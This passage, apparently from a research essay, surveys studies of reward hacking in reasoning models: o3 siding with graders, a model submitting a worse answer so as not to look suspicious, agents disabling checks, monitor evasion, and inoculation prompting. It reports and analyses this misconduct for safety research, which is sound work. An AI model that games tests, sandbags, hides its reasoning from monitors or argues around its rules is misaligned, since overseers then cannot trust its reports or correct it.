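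A model can also fail to act on what it knows when it has nothing to gain. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an AI agent moving through a simple grid. In three examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found something similar in a medical test of a 7-billion-parameter model. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time, but the model's written answers identified only 45% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other, but the result doesn't mean much because the two measure different things. Still, the model evidently held information that it didn't use.

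Lapses like these probably explain some apparent hacks. METR left one task out of its totals because it couldn't tell whether models were breaking a rule deliberately or had forgotten it. But there is no reason to expect lapses to favor whatever behavior the grader rewards. Forgetfulness doesn't explain why o3 disabled the timing of its own program, or why the late checkpoint lied much less when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

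### Answers given after the fact

o3 may not have judged its plan until METR asked about it, just as a person who acts without thinking may see only afterward that the action was wrong. The question may even have prompted o3 to think the plan was wrong, since people seldom ask whether a plan fits the user's intention unless they have doubts. If o3 first judged the plan when asked, its answers would show that it could recognize cheating, but not that it had done so while cheating.

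What a model writes before it acts is better evidence. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on o3's reasoning from 2,752 past queries, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones. METR confirmed that the high-scoring cases contained reasoning about reward hacking, similar to the explanations o3 gave in its visible output. OpenAI's research on what it calls "metagaming" includes an example in which a model given an impossible coding task wrote about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Rogero quotes reasoning in which OpenAI models in training planned to "fudge" an answer or wrote "Let's hack." But programmers call any inelegant fix a "hack", so the word alone doesn't show that a model thought it was doing something wrong.

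Models often notice a shortcut without objecting to it. In *BAITBENCH*, an AI judge read what agents had written in 681 runs that involved reward hacking. The agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy in 43% of these runs, and explicitly questioned whether the method was valid in only about 17%. Thaman, whom Rogero quotes, found a written rationale in 72% of hacking episodes and thought that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The agents in these studies may have thought the shortcuts were acceptable, or training may have taught them to describe whatever they did as a success.

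Concealment is harder to explain as an innocent mistake. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. The model reasoned that a perfect score would "look suspicious if anyone checks". This is stronger evidence than a later confession, because the model expected an objection and changed what it did. It is only one case, though, and doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

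Written reasoning can also leave things out, so a transcript without incriminating reasoning is weak evidence that the model did not cheat. The o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal it, but they aimed their final actions at the grader in 39% to 42%. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

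### Unclear instructions and games

Some tests make it hard to tell what the user wants. If the unit tests contradict the instructions, a model that changes its code to pass them may think the tests are right. *Steering RL training* recommends always rewarding the correct answer, so that a model has no reason to think the user wants the wrong one.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* deliberately leaves some ambiguity about what is allowed. In its version of the word game Wordle, the answer is in a file that the prompt doesn't forbid the model to read. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate in all five models tested, though never to zero, so unclear rules may account for some of the cheating. The paper argues that the hacks are deliberate, since models discuss them in their reasoning and, after cheating once, almost always cheat again. The reasoning is useful evidence, but the repetition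 isn't, because a model that thought it was allowed to read the file would also keep reading it. The paper acknowledges that a model might open a file out of curiosity.

The tests in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an online post about o3's training, make confusion a less likely explanation. The model has to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn a reward, contrary to the instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It still sometimes did so when the prompt explained that this would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it. It even decoded a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, which takes far more effort than following the instructions. But when the hint labeled the number a "cost" or "loss" instead of a reward, the model didn't pursue it, so it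 wasn't just following any hint it found.

Even here, the model may not have believed the instructions. When a prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, the late checkpoint sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. According to the post, it also often concluded, after long reasoning, that developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. Clearer wording can't solve this, because such a model can suspect a hidden purpose behind any instruction.

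This is close to METR's suggestion that models may see its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. That is most plausible for cybersecurity tests, where breaking into things is already the task. It fits less well with o3's ten verdicts, since a model that thought the trick was welcome should have said that it matched the user's intention. It also doesn't easily explain the agents in ordinary coding sessions that invented a user's answers or disabled checks. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when a sentence identified the task as part of a benchmark. One would expect the opposite if the model cheated because it took the task for a game. But the sentence also said that the benchmark measured agents' behavior, which may have made the model more careful.

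Cheating could also be a habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* describes Claude Opus as obeying an "overpowering urge" and expresses doubt that it is pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user or fooling a judge. A habit would explain why a model keeps using tricks that have stopped working. It doesn't explain the late o3 checkpoint very well, which changed its behavior to match new beliefs about the grader, including beliefs about which coding styles the grader preferred. No real grader had taught it to prefer those styles for that reason.

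### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different responses to changes in the task.

| Why the model cheats | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| It misunderstands the task | State the rule and check that the model understands it before it starts | Cheating nearly stops |
| It thinks the task is a game | Study real work that the model has no reason to see as a test | Cheating nearly stops |
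| It has learned a habit | Keep the task the same but make the exploit useless | Cheating continues for a while |
| It wants the grader's approval | Change only what it believes the grader rewards | Its behavior follows the new belief |

Several explanations can be true of one model, and how much each contributes may vary between tasks. Højmark and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that, late in its capabilities training, o3 partly wanted the grader's approval. It doesn't show that the same motive explains every hack by a released model.

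A more direct test of knowledge would be to ask a model about an exploit before it has used one and has a reason to defend it. Researchers could describe the exploit to one copy of the model and ask whether the user would approve, then give the task to other copies that hadn't seen the question. If those copies used exploits that the first copy had reliably said the user wouldn't approve of, they probably didn't misunderstand what the user wanted. Researchers would still need to check, from the copies' reasoning or from signs of concealment, that the copies recognized they were using an exploit.

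Evidence that a model wants the grader's approval wouldn't show why it wants it. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal wouldn't reveal itself over a trivial hint. The post's author replies that such a model would risk little, because developers rarely respond to small misbehavior with enough retraining to remove the goal. The author doubts that this version of o3 was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, mainly because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks, but thinks its reasoning was too convoluted to tell what kind of reward-seeker it was.

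## Whether alignment training carries over to coding tasks

The o3 checkpoints that sided with the grader had no safety training, so they can't show whether such training would have stopped them. Several other studies test this more directly. Some train a model on documents or conversations that teach good conduct, then give it coding tasks on which it can cheat. Others train a model to cheat, then test its behavior elsewhere. If alignment generalizes further than capabilities, restraint should carry over to new tasks at least as well as cheating does.

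### A rule against gaming tests

Developers often train a model to have a consistent character, which they describe in a document called a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, wrote constitutions with five rules for gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. Three told the model to avoid serious harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two told it to take America's side and to prefer six particular cheeses. The original model had neither preference, so these two rules made it easy to see whether the training had worked.

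The model trained on invented documents about its rules, then on answers it had written with the constitution in view. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, another AI judged whether the model's answers followed the rules. By the end, the model almost always chose the American company and the right cheese. It could also discuss weak graders sensibly. In one training example, a user asks whether a test that checks only that a value isn't empty is meaningful, and the model replies that the check is very shallow.

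This training reduced some kinds of cheating. School of Reward Hacks (Taylor et al., 2025) is a collection of 1,073 short tasks, only 100 of which involve code. Each prompt states a grading method that is easy to exploit, such as giving a thank-you note points for every word like "grateful". The character-trained models exploited these methods less often than the original model. But the rule against gaming evaluations did not carry over to larger software tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench*, where cheating matters most. A model can pass those tasks only by cheating, and the character-trained models cheated about as often as the original.

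Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models for 50 steps on coding tasks with exploitable graders, about 16,000 attempts in all. In some tasks, the model had to rewrite part of a software library without using the original, which was still on the machine. On the shorter problems in *ImpossibleBench*, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose from about 0.5% to 52% for a model whose constitution simply assigned it the rules, and ended at 13% for another whose constitution justified the rules by America's interests.

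The difference between 52% and 13% is weak evidence that giving reasons for rules helps. The first figure is an average of only two training runs and the second of three, and the researchers found that the two models differed no more than repeated runs of the same model did. Their counts of hacks imply an average of roughly 29% across all the character-trained runs on these problems. On the larger software tasks, the counts imply about 15% for the character-trained models and 19% for the original. Character training may have reduced hacking a little, but it didn't prevent it.

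Character training may have lowered how often a model tries an exploit (*h* in the selection formula), but not to zero. After training instead on coding tasks whose tests they couldn't edit, the two character-trained models hacked only 0.5% and 6.4% of the shorter problems. The exploitable graders therefore caused most of the increase in hacking.

They also tried rewarding the models for following the constitution throughout the coding training. Single answers to questions about the rules, some of them about gaming a metric, made up about a quarter of the text the models produced. The models cheated no less in the long coding sessions of *ImpossibleBench*. But on *School of Reward Hacks*, which also tests single answers, their hack rates were 26% and 24%, compared with 37% for both models when ordinary chat replaced the questions.

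This counts against a strong form of the alignment-further thesis, but some restraint remained. Even without the extra questions, the character-trained models that had learned to cheat at programming cheated about half as often as the original on School of Reward Hacks. The experiment was also a hard test, because every coding task had an exploitable grader and the model was small. The researchers suggest that rewarding adherence to the constitution in coding tasks, rather than in one-turn questions, might work better.

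### Arguing around a rule

A model can retain a rule but reason that it doesn't apply. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Character training slowed the rise in harmful answers, but after 120 steps the character-trained models gave them about as often as the original model. In 92% of these cases, the character-trained models first reasoned that the rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

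The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused even the delay. A version of the model trained on a constitution without that rule learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the version trained with it. Practice at consulting any set of rules may have been enough to slow the learning.

A monitor could treat this kind of reasoning, in which a model talks itself out of a rule, as a warning sign. But on the larger software tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. On the 70 tasks where every model had cheated, the monitors did about equally well across models. The character-trained models had mostly cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot, and there is no sign that they hid it better. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a study by Colognese and Ward, who gave models an anti-cheating character and then rewarded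 cheating. The models that learned to hack anyway more often left the hack out of their reasoning.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Alignment training can also come earlier, before a model learns to reason. Language models' training data includes a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize control, and some researchers worry that this teaches models to behave the same way. If so, training on text about well-behaved AI might help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, describes a test of this idea on a model about the size of o4-mini.

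The researchers made three versions of the model. One trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action, another on the same number in which they choose the misaligned one, and the third on neither. The documents included invented news articles, lectures and film plots. All three then went through the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and questions with checkable answers. None had safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

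On multiple-choice questions about similar stories, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier study that supplied the documents. In more varied chat tests, the kind of document made little difference. Both versions trained on documents about AI conduct did at least as well as the one that wasn't, and the version trained on documents about bad conduct did best on one benchmark. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making alignment a more prominent topic, whichever choice the AI in the story makes.

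The average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly in tests where the model acted as an agent. These tests included coding tasks with impossible demands, such as a running time no program could achieve. The amount of reinforcement learning affected the results more than the documents did.

The result may reflect a weak form of alignment training more than a failure of alignment to generalize, because a story about an honest AI has little in common with a failing unit test. The experiment used only one collection of documents. OpenAI says that other kinds, such as demonstrations of good behavior or explanations of a model's rules, might work better, and that the amount of text may have been too small.

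### Rewarding good conduct in other fields

OpenAI had better results when it rewarded good behavior directly. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training a model on invented but realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. In one, a user preparing a blog post about turmeric asks whether a medical study the model mentioned earlier is real. The model earns a high reward for retracting the claim and saying what the evidence supports.

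These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model used the same amount of computation on the standard mixture alone. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests unlike its training data, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It also did better on tests of ability, including a gain of about 7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

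The most informative version of the experiment for reward hacking added only conversations about health to the training data. The model's score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Because none of the added data concerned programming, this is the best evidence that good conduct taught in other domains can carry over to tasks that can be hacked. But if the score is the share of tasks on which the model didn't cheat, the model trained with the health conversations still cheated on 60% of them.

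When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of good conduct, the model did not improve significantly on ten representative tests. This supports their view that improvement depends on rewarding good conduct, not just adding data, although none of the ten was a coding test.

Some of the improvement could come from greater caution. The model trained on all the traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The trained model may also have become better at recognizing tests, but it still improved on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

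A few conversations about health did more to curb cheating than a constitution that forbade it, though the comparison is rough because the two models differed in size and training. One likely reason for the difference is that Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on every coding task, while OpenAI used its standard mixture, which presumably rewarded cheating much less often. Khursheed and colleagues similarly note that in earlier studies where alignment training survived later reinforcement learning, the later training didn't reward the opposite behavior. Good conduct learned elsewhere seems to carry over to coding when the coding tasks neither reward nor punish cheating much, but not when they consistently reward it.

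Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of good behavior depend on a few shared traits, which would explain why training in one field helps in another. They compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was only about 0.11, but a single factor explained 28% of the variation in scores, more than chance would produce. Alignment as measured by these tests is therefore partly a single trait, but a model's score on one test is still a poor guide to its score on another.

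### From cheating to other misconduct

Training a model to behave badly on one task can also make it behave badly on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user is fairly malicious, so the result didn't show that ordinary reward hacking would have the same effect.

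In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate answers that exploited the stated grading method on mostly harmless tasks. The models also became misaligned in other ways. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Inoculation Prompting*. Their model gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions after training on the cheating answers, but not after training on very similar examples without the cheating.

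A model that learns to cheat may misbehave elsewhere because it comes to see itself as bad, but training that involves no dishonesty can also produce misconduct. Tan and colleagues got misaligned answers from a model they had trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model may still treat such data as a sign of ill will and move away from its usual helpful character. Some of the misconduct that follows training on hacks may therefore come from learning to be an odd assistant, rather than from anything specific to cheating.

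In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that discover exploits under a reward rather than imitate written examples, in a setting close to a real training run. They first gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments with exploitable graders. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models reliably learned to exploit the graders and began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training. Rogero reports that the other misbehavior included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. The timing suggests that learning to cheat caused the other misbehavior, since a general side effect of training would have had no reason to appear at that point.

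Learning to hack doesn't always make a model misaligned in other ways. After Khursheed and colleagues taught their models to hack, the rate of extreme misaligned answers stayed at or below 0.5%. One character-trained model's rate of lying on an honesty test did rise from 18.6% to 29.4%, but ordinary coding training, which didn't reward hacks, had raised it to 25.2%, so learning to hack can account for only part of the increase.

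The difference from Anthropic's result could come from the small model and short training run, or from the two studies' different tests of misconduct. It could also come from the documents that taught Anthropic's models about hacks beforehand, if those documents also influenced what the models inferred about themselves from hacking. There is little direct evidence yet for any of these explanations, so a developer can't assume that a model that cheats at programming will become dangerous elsewhere, or that it won't.

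### A repair that worked only in conversation

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair their models with training from human feedback, the standard method for making a chat model safe. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in tests where the models acted as agents. The training had used chat-like prompts, so the models improved in the setting where they were trained.

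Dubiński and colleagues produced a small version of the same problem. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a prompt told it to format its answers as Python text, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

The effect was much larger when the insecure code and the good conversations were in the same training set. When 20% of that set was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 22.3% of the same questions under the Python prompt. The prompt's resemblance to the bad training data was enough to bring back the broad misconduct, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

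Dubiński and colleagues' explanation is that training can shift a model's general behavior and can also teach it to behave differently in a particular context. Good conversations counteract the general shift but may not change the context-specific behavior. This also fits Khursheed and colleagues' finding that rewarding a rule in one-turn questions reduced cheating on one-turn tasks but not on coding tasks.

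For a coding model, the cue for misbehavior might just be a code repository and failing tests. A developer who checks the repaired model only in conversation would then find no problem and release a model that still misbehaves when working as an agent.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting takes a different approach. The developer leaves the cheating in the training data and changes the instructions so that cheating is what the user asked for. Suppose the data includes the median function that simply lists the answers to three tests. The procedure is then:

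1. Add an instruction to the prompt that asks for code that passes the given tests and needn't work on anything else.
2. Train the model on the changed prompt and the original cheating answer.
3. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

The developer hopes the model learns to cheat only when asked. Reinforcement learning has no ready-made answers, so the developer uses a prompt that permits hacking while the model makes its attempts, and keeps the same prompt when training updates the model.

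Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on Qwen-2-7B. They trained the model only on programs that passed one visible test by writing out the expected value, and counted a program as a hack if it passed that test but failed two hidden ones. The model hacked less and solved more problems correctly when trained with inoculation than without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than it had before training. They think the model learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating programs, without adopting the cheating.

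The exact wording of the instruction matters a good deal. In another of their experiments, on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behavior did little in any of the settings. But adding the instruction to data without any cheating did not significantly harm performance on the trained tasks, so a developer doesn't have to know which examples contain cheating.

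Anthropic's results are the most relevant to reasoning models. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced the spread of misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, and that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

A training method can reduce the spread of misconduct to other tasks without reducing cheating itself. Tan and colleagues inoculated their models with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This made misaligned answers to unrelated questions much rarer, including in the model trained on School of Reward Hacks. But the models still showed the narrow behavior they were trained on, even without the sentence. Tan and colleagues think this may be because the sentence described malice in general rather than the particular behavior. Wichers and colleagues used instructions that described the hack itself,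 and these did reduce hacking.

### Why permission might help

Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works by making the unwanted behavior less surprising. When a model trains on an example, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the example's answer. In the simplest case, where the model only chooses between cheating and not cheating, training on an example of cheating pushes the model toward cheating in proportion to 1 − P. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would cheat on an ordinary prompt 1% of the time, so 1 − P is 0.99. If an instruction to cheat raises P to 90%, 1 − P falls to 0.10, and the push is about a tenth as strong. Because the model already does what the example shows, there is little pressure to change its behavior in general.

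One of their experiments supports this fairly directly. They taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capital letters and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations could inoculate the model only after it had learned the association. The words were the same both times, so the effect depended on whether the model already associated them with the behavior. Wichers and colleagues similarly found that instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training usually worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings.

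Their main coding experiment fits less well. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model hack, yet some of them still inoculated it. The model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so these instructions may have taken effect only once training was under way. Another possibility is that they raised the probability of hacking, but by too little to show up in the model's answers.

MacDiarmid and colleagues offer a related explanation for why cheating spreads to other misconduct. A model learns from its pretraining text that those who cheat tend to misbehave in other ways too, so training it to cheat against its instructions strengthens a rule-breaking character. The association no longer applies when the model has permission to cheat, because cheating is then consistent with being an obedient assistant.

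Under this explanation, the immediate instructions matter, and a more general belief that hacking is acceptable may not replace them. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. These documents did not prevent emergent misalignment once the models learned to hack.

Both sides of the dispute can use these results. Millidge's side can point out that a developer can influence what a model learns from an exploit by adding one sentence, even while the grader stays broken. A model trained this way could become very skilled at exploiting graders without becoming less aligned in ordinary use. But a disposition that depends on one sentence in the training prompt looks rather like the free parameter that Soares took a system's goals to be. If training on cheating answers can produce either a helpful model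 or a hostile one, the developer has to get the framing right, and can't tell from the answers alone whether they have.

### When the old behavior comes back

Inoculation teaches a model to behave badly under one kind of prompt, and that prompt can, as expected, bring the behavior back, but Dubiński and colleagues found that other prompts can too. They gave harmless system prompts, such as one describing a direct, honest assistant, to GPT-4.1 models that had been inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence while training on insecure code. The models again gave misaligned answers. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so under those prompts.

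In another experiment, the training data contained hints that the model was Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31% of the time. Inoculating it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying largely removed the behavior in nine of ten training runs. But when tested with that same instruction, the model gave Hitler's name close to 100% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behavior back in some runs.

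An inoculated coding model might therefore start to cheat when a user mentions cheating, even to forbid it. Claude Opus 4.6 did hack more on computer-use tasks when told not to, which is consistent with this. But nobody has shown that inoculation was the cause, and Claude Mythos Preview responded to such instructions as intended.

Most of these experiments differed from Anthropic's training because they used answers that the model hadn't written and that contained no reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested each difference separately, using models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. They measured how often these models gave misaligned answers to other questions under the exact inoculation prompt.

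| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model's, without reasoning | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own, without reasoning | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written with reasoning that the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, with its reasoning | 3.1% |

Both changes helped. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer caused any misaligned answers. The same training didn't help Qwen3-32B in this way, so it isn't a dependable fix. The reasoning probably helps because it states the excuse in full (for instance, that the user wants a wrong answer) and so works as a longer inoculation prompt.

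MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar difference. They took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was okay, and trained a model to imitate the result. Misalignment still spread, especially in agentic tests. Permission to hack seems to limit this spread better when the model has it while deciding what to do.

Dubiński and colleagues also think reward hacking is easier to inoculate against than insecure code or a Nazi persona, because models associate it less strongly with other wrongdoing. They did not test reward hacking or full reinforcement learning. Their results are good evidence that inoculation can leave misconduct that appears only when a cue is present, but they don't show how often this happens in a model like Claude.

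To find out, a developer would have to test the model under prompts that might act as cues, but there are far too many to try. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to narrow the search by comparing the model's internal activity just before it answers under different prompts. The closer this activity was to the activity under the inoculation prompt, the more of the suppressed behavior the prompt brought back. Similarity in internal activity predicted this effect better than similarity in wording did. A developer that knows which inoculation prompts it used could test the prompts that produce the most similar activity before release. Outside testers usually have neither the inoculation prompts nor access to the model's internal activity.

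## Whether weak graders hold back capabilities as much as alignment

The claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities is a comparison, so refuting it requires evidence that capabilities generalize better, not just that alignment often fails. If weak graders produced models that were both dishonest and incompetent, reward hacking would be a serious problem for developers, but it wouldn't show which of the two generalizes further.

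### From reward hacking to the capabilities-further thesis

Someone who cites reward hacking against Millidge needs an argument like this:

1. Reasoning models exploit graders, including on tasks unlike the ones they trained on.
2. When they do, their alignment has failed to carry over to a new situation.
3. Their capabilities carry over to the same situations better.
4. This difference will last or grow as models become much more capable.
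5. Therefore, capabilities generalize further than alignment.

There is good evidence that models exploit unfamiliar graders (premise 1), although hack rates range from zero to well over half.

These cases are less clear evidence that alignment fails to carry over (premise 2). A model that was rewarded for cheating in training and then cheats in a test has carried over what it learned, but it learned the wrong thing. Supporting the premise would take a model that learned good conduct and then failed to show it elsewhere. Khursheed and colleagues' character-trained models come close, since they could discuss weak graders sensibly but cheated on larger software tasks about as often as the original model. OpenAI's health conversations are evidence against the premise, because they reduced cheating on code.

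The comparison with capabilities (premise 3) may also be unfair. METR notes that its tests probably resemble the environments where models learn to get high scores more than the settings where they learn to follow instructions. If so, the tests measure skill under conditions similar to those it was trained in, but good conduct under less similar ones. METR accepts that more training in good conduct, in more varied environments, might stop models from exploiting automatic scoring.

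### The reply that bad grading spoils both

Defenders of Millidge's view have a stronger reply to premise 3. Reward hacking comes from faults in how a task is scored, and capability training depends on the same scores. A model that earns its reward by overwriting tests gets little practice at programming. In Countdown-Code, some models produced fewer correct solutions as hacking spread. Qwen3-Coder-Next learned to work through longer problems after its developers blocked an exploit.

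*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this harm using tasks for which a program can compute the exact reward, including whether the model reached its decision for the right reasons. It tests seven faulty graders, each with an error at one stage of the scoring. In every replication run, training with one grader that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training with the exact grader, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Models exploited another over-accepting grader even more.

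Grading errors can hurt a model's performance beyond the training task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one of them, errors that depended partly on the answer's format lowered a small Llama model's score on a set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9.

The same repairs can help with both problems. METR suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring code, instead of punishing the model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a way to correct training by auditing some of the model's answers. In simple one-step decision problems, this method reduced hacking and increased the number of correct answers. Developers who only want capable models therefore have a reason to fix many of the grading faults that also lead models to cheat.

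### Random errors and exploitable errors

How much a bad grader harms training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the grader accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of correct ones, at random, the average reward is

f + (1 − f − m)r

Suppose a grader errs at random, accepting a wrong answer with probability f = 0.1 and rejecting a correct one with probability m = 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 0.8, a difference of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. Training still favors correct answers, but the model learns more slowly. It can't learn to exploit the errors, because nothing it does makes a random error more likely.

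*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on short programming problems. With random error rates of up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score with clean rewards, and at 30% it stayed within about two. The paper warns that the true losses could be larger. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a Qwen model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

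Exploitable errors are much more harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) adds trigger patterns to an otherwise accurate checker for arithmetic problems and finds that the resulting errors can delay training, leave the model stuck at a lower level, or make it collapse. In arithmetic experiments of this kind by Gupta and Joshi, the model ended up solving 85.6% of the problems with a clean checker, 64.3% with one that wrongly accepted answers opening with "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that wrongly accepted answers containing "python".

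A trigger that worked only half the time wasn't exploited at all. The rough model of how exploits spread predicts this if honest attempts succeed more than half the time, because honest work then earns more reward.

So far, the reply holds up quite well. Random grading errors usually do limited harm to capabilities and don't teach cheating, but errors the model can trigger can ruin its performance and teach it to cheat.

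### When only some tasks are exploitable

In Countdown-Code and the "python" experiment, every task had the same weakness, so a model could earn full reward with no skill. A large training run probably mixes sound and faulty tasks, which changes the comparison between capabilities and alignment.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of its training tasks honestly. A fraction q of the tasks also have an exploit that always works, and these tasks are as hard to solve honestly as the rest. An honest model gets a reward on 60% of tasks. A model with the same skill that cheats on tasks it can't solve gets a reward on a fraction 0.6 + 0.4q, while a model with no skill that cheats whenever it can gets a reward on only q. Skill therefore adds 0.6(1 − q) to a cheating model's reward, and cheating adds 0.4q to a skilled model's reward.

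| Exploitable tasks | Extra reward from skill | Extra reward from cheating |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 57 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 30 points | 20 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 40 points |

If 5% of tasks are exploitable, training still strongly rewards skill but also slightly rewards cheating, so the likely result is a capable model that cheats where it can. Training stops rewarding skill only when nearly every task is exploitable. This supports the capabilities-further thesis, because a few bad tasks hardly slow the growth of skill but are enough to reward dishonesty. But the reward for cheating is small, so other training might outweigh it, as OpenAI's small share of conversations about good conduct suggests.

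Some experiments fit this picture. Gupta and Joshi cover a study of leaky programming tests in which the leaks inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. The leaks evidently didn't harm the model's skill, but accuracy doesn't show whether they made the model more willing to cheat.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained to answer medical and science questions, with an AI grader scoring the answers against a list of criteria. The weaker of two graders agreed with a panel of reference graders 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. When the weaker grader supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then leveled off. The model had still learned something useful from a grader it was partly fooling. Training with the stronger grader reduced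 the reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

A fall in honest solutions may also overstate how much skill a model has lost, since a model that always cheats might still be able to do the work. In Cursor's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up fixes for bugs that it could apparently, in most cases, have fixed itself. GPT-5.6 Sol still did well on long tasks when METR counted every detected cheat as a failure. These models became very capable despite whatever faults their training had. The small models in the collapse experiments may have lost their skill or just stopped using it. Researchers could find out which by closing the exploit and retesting the same models.

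### Why most kinds of training improve capabilities

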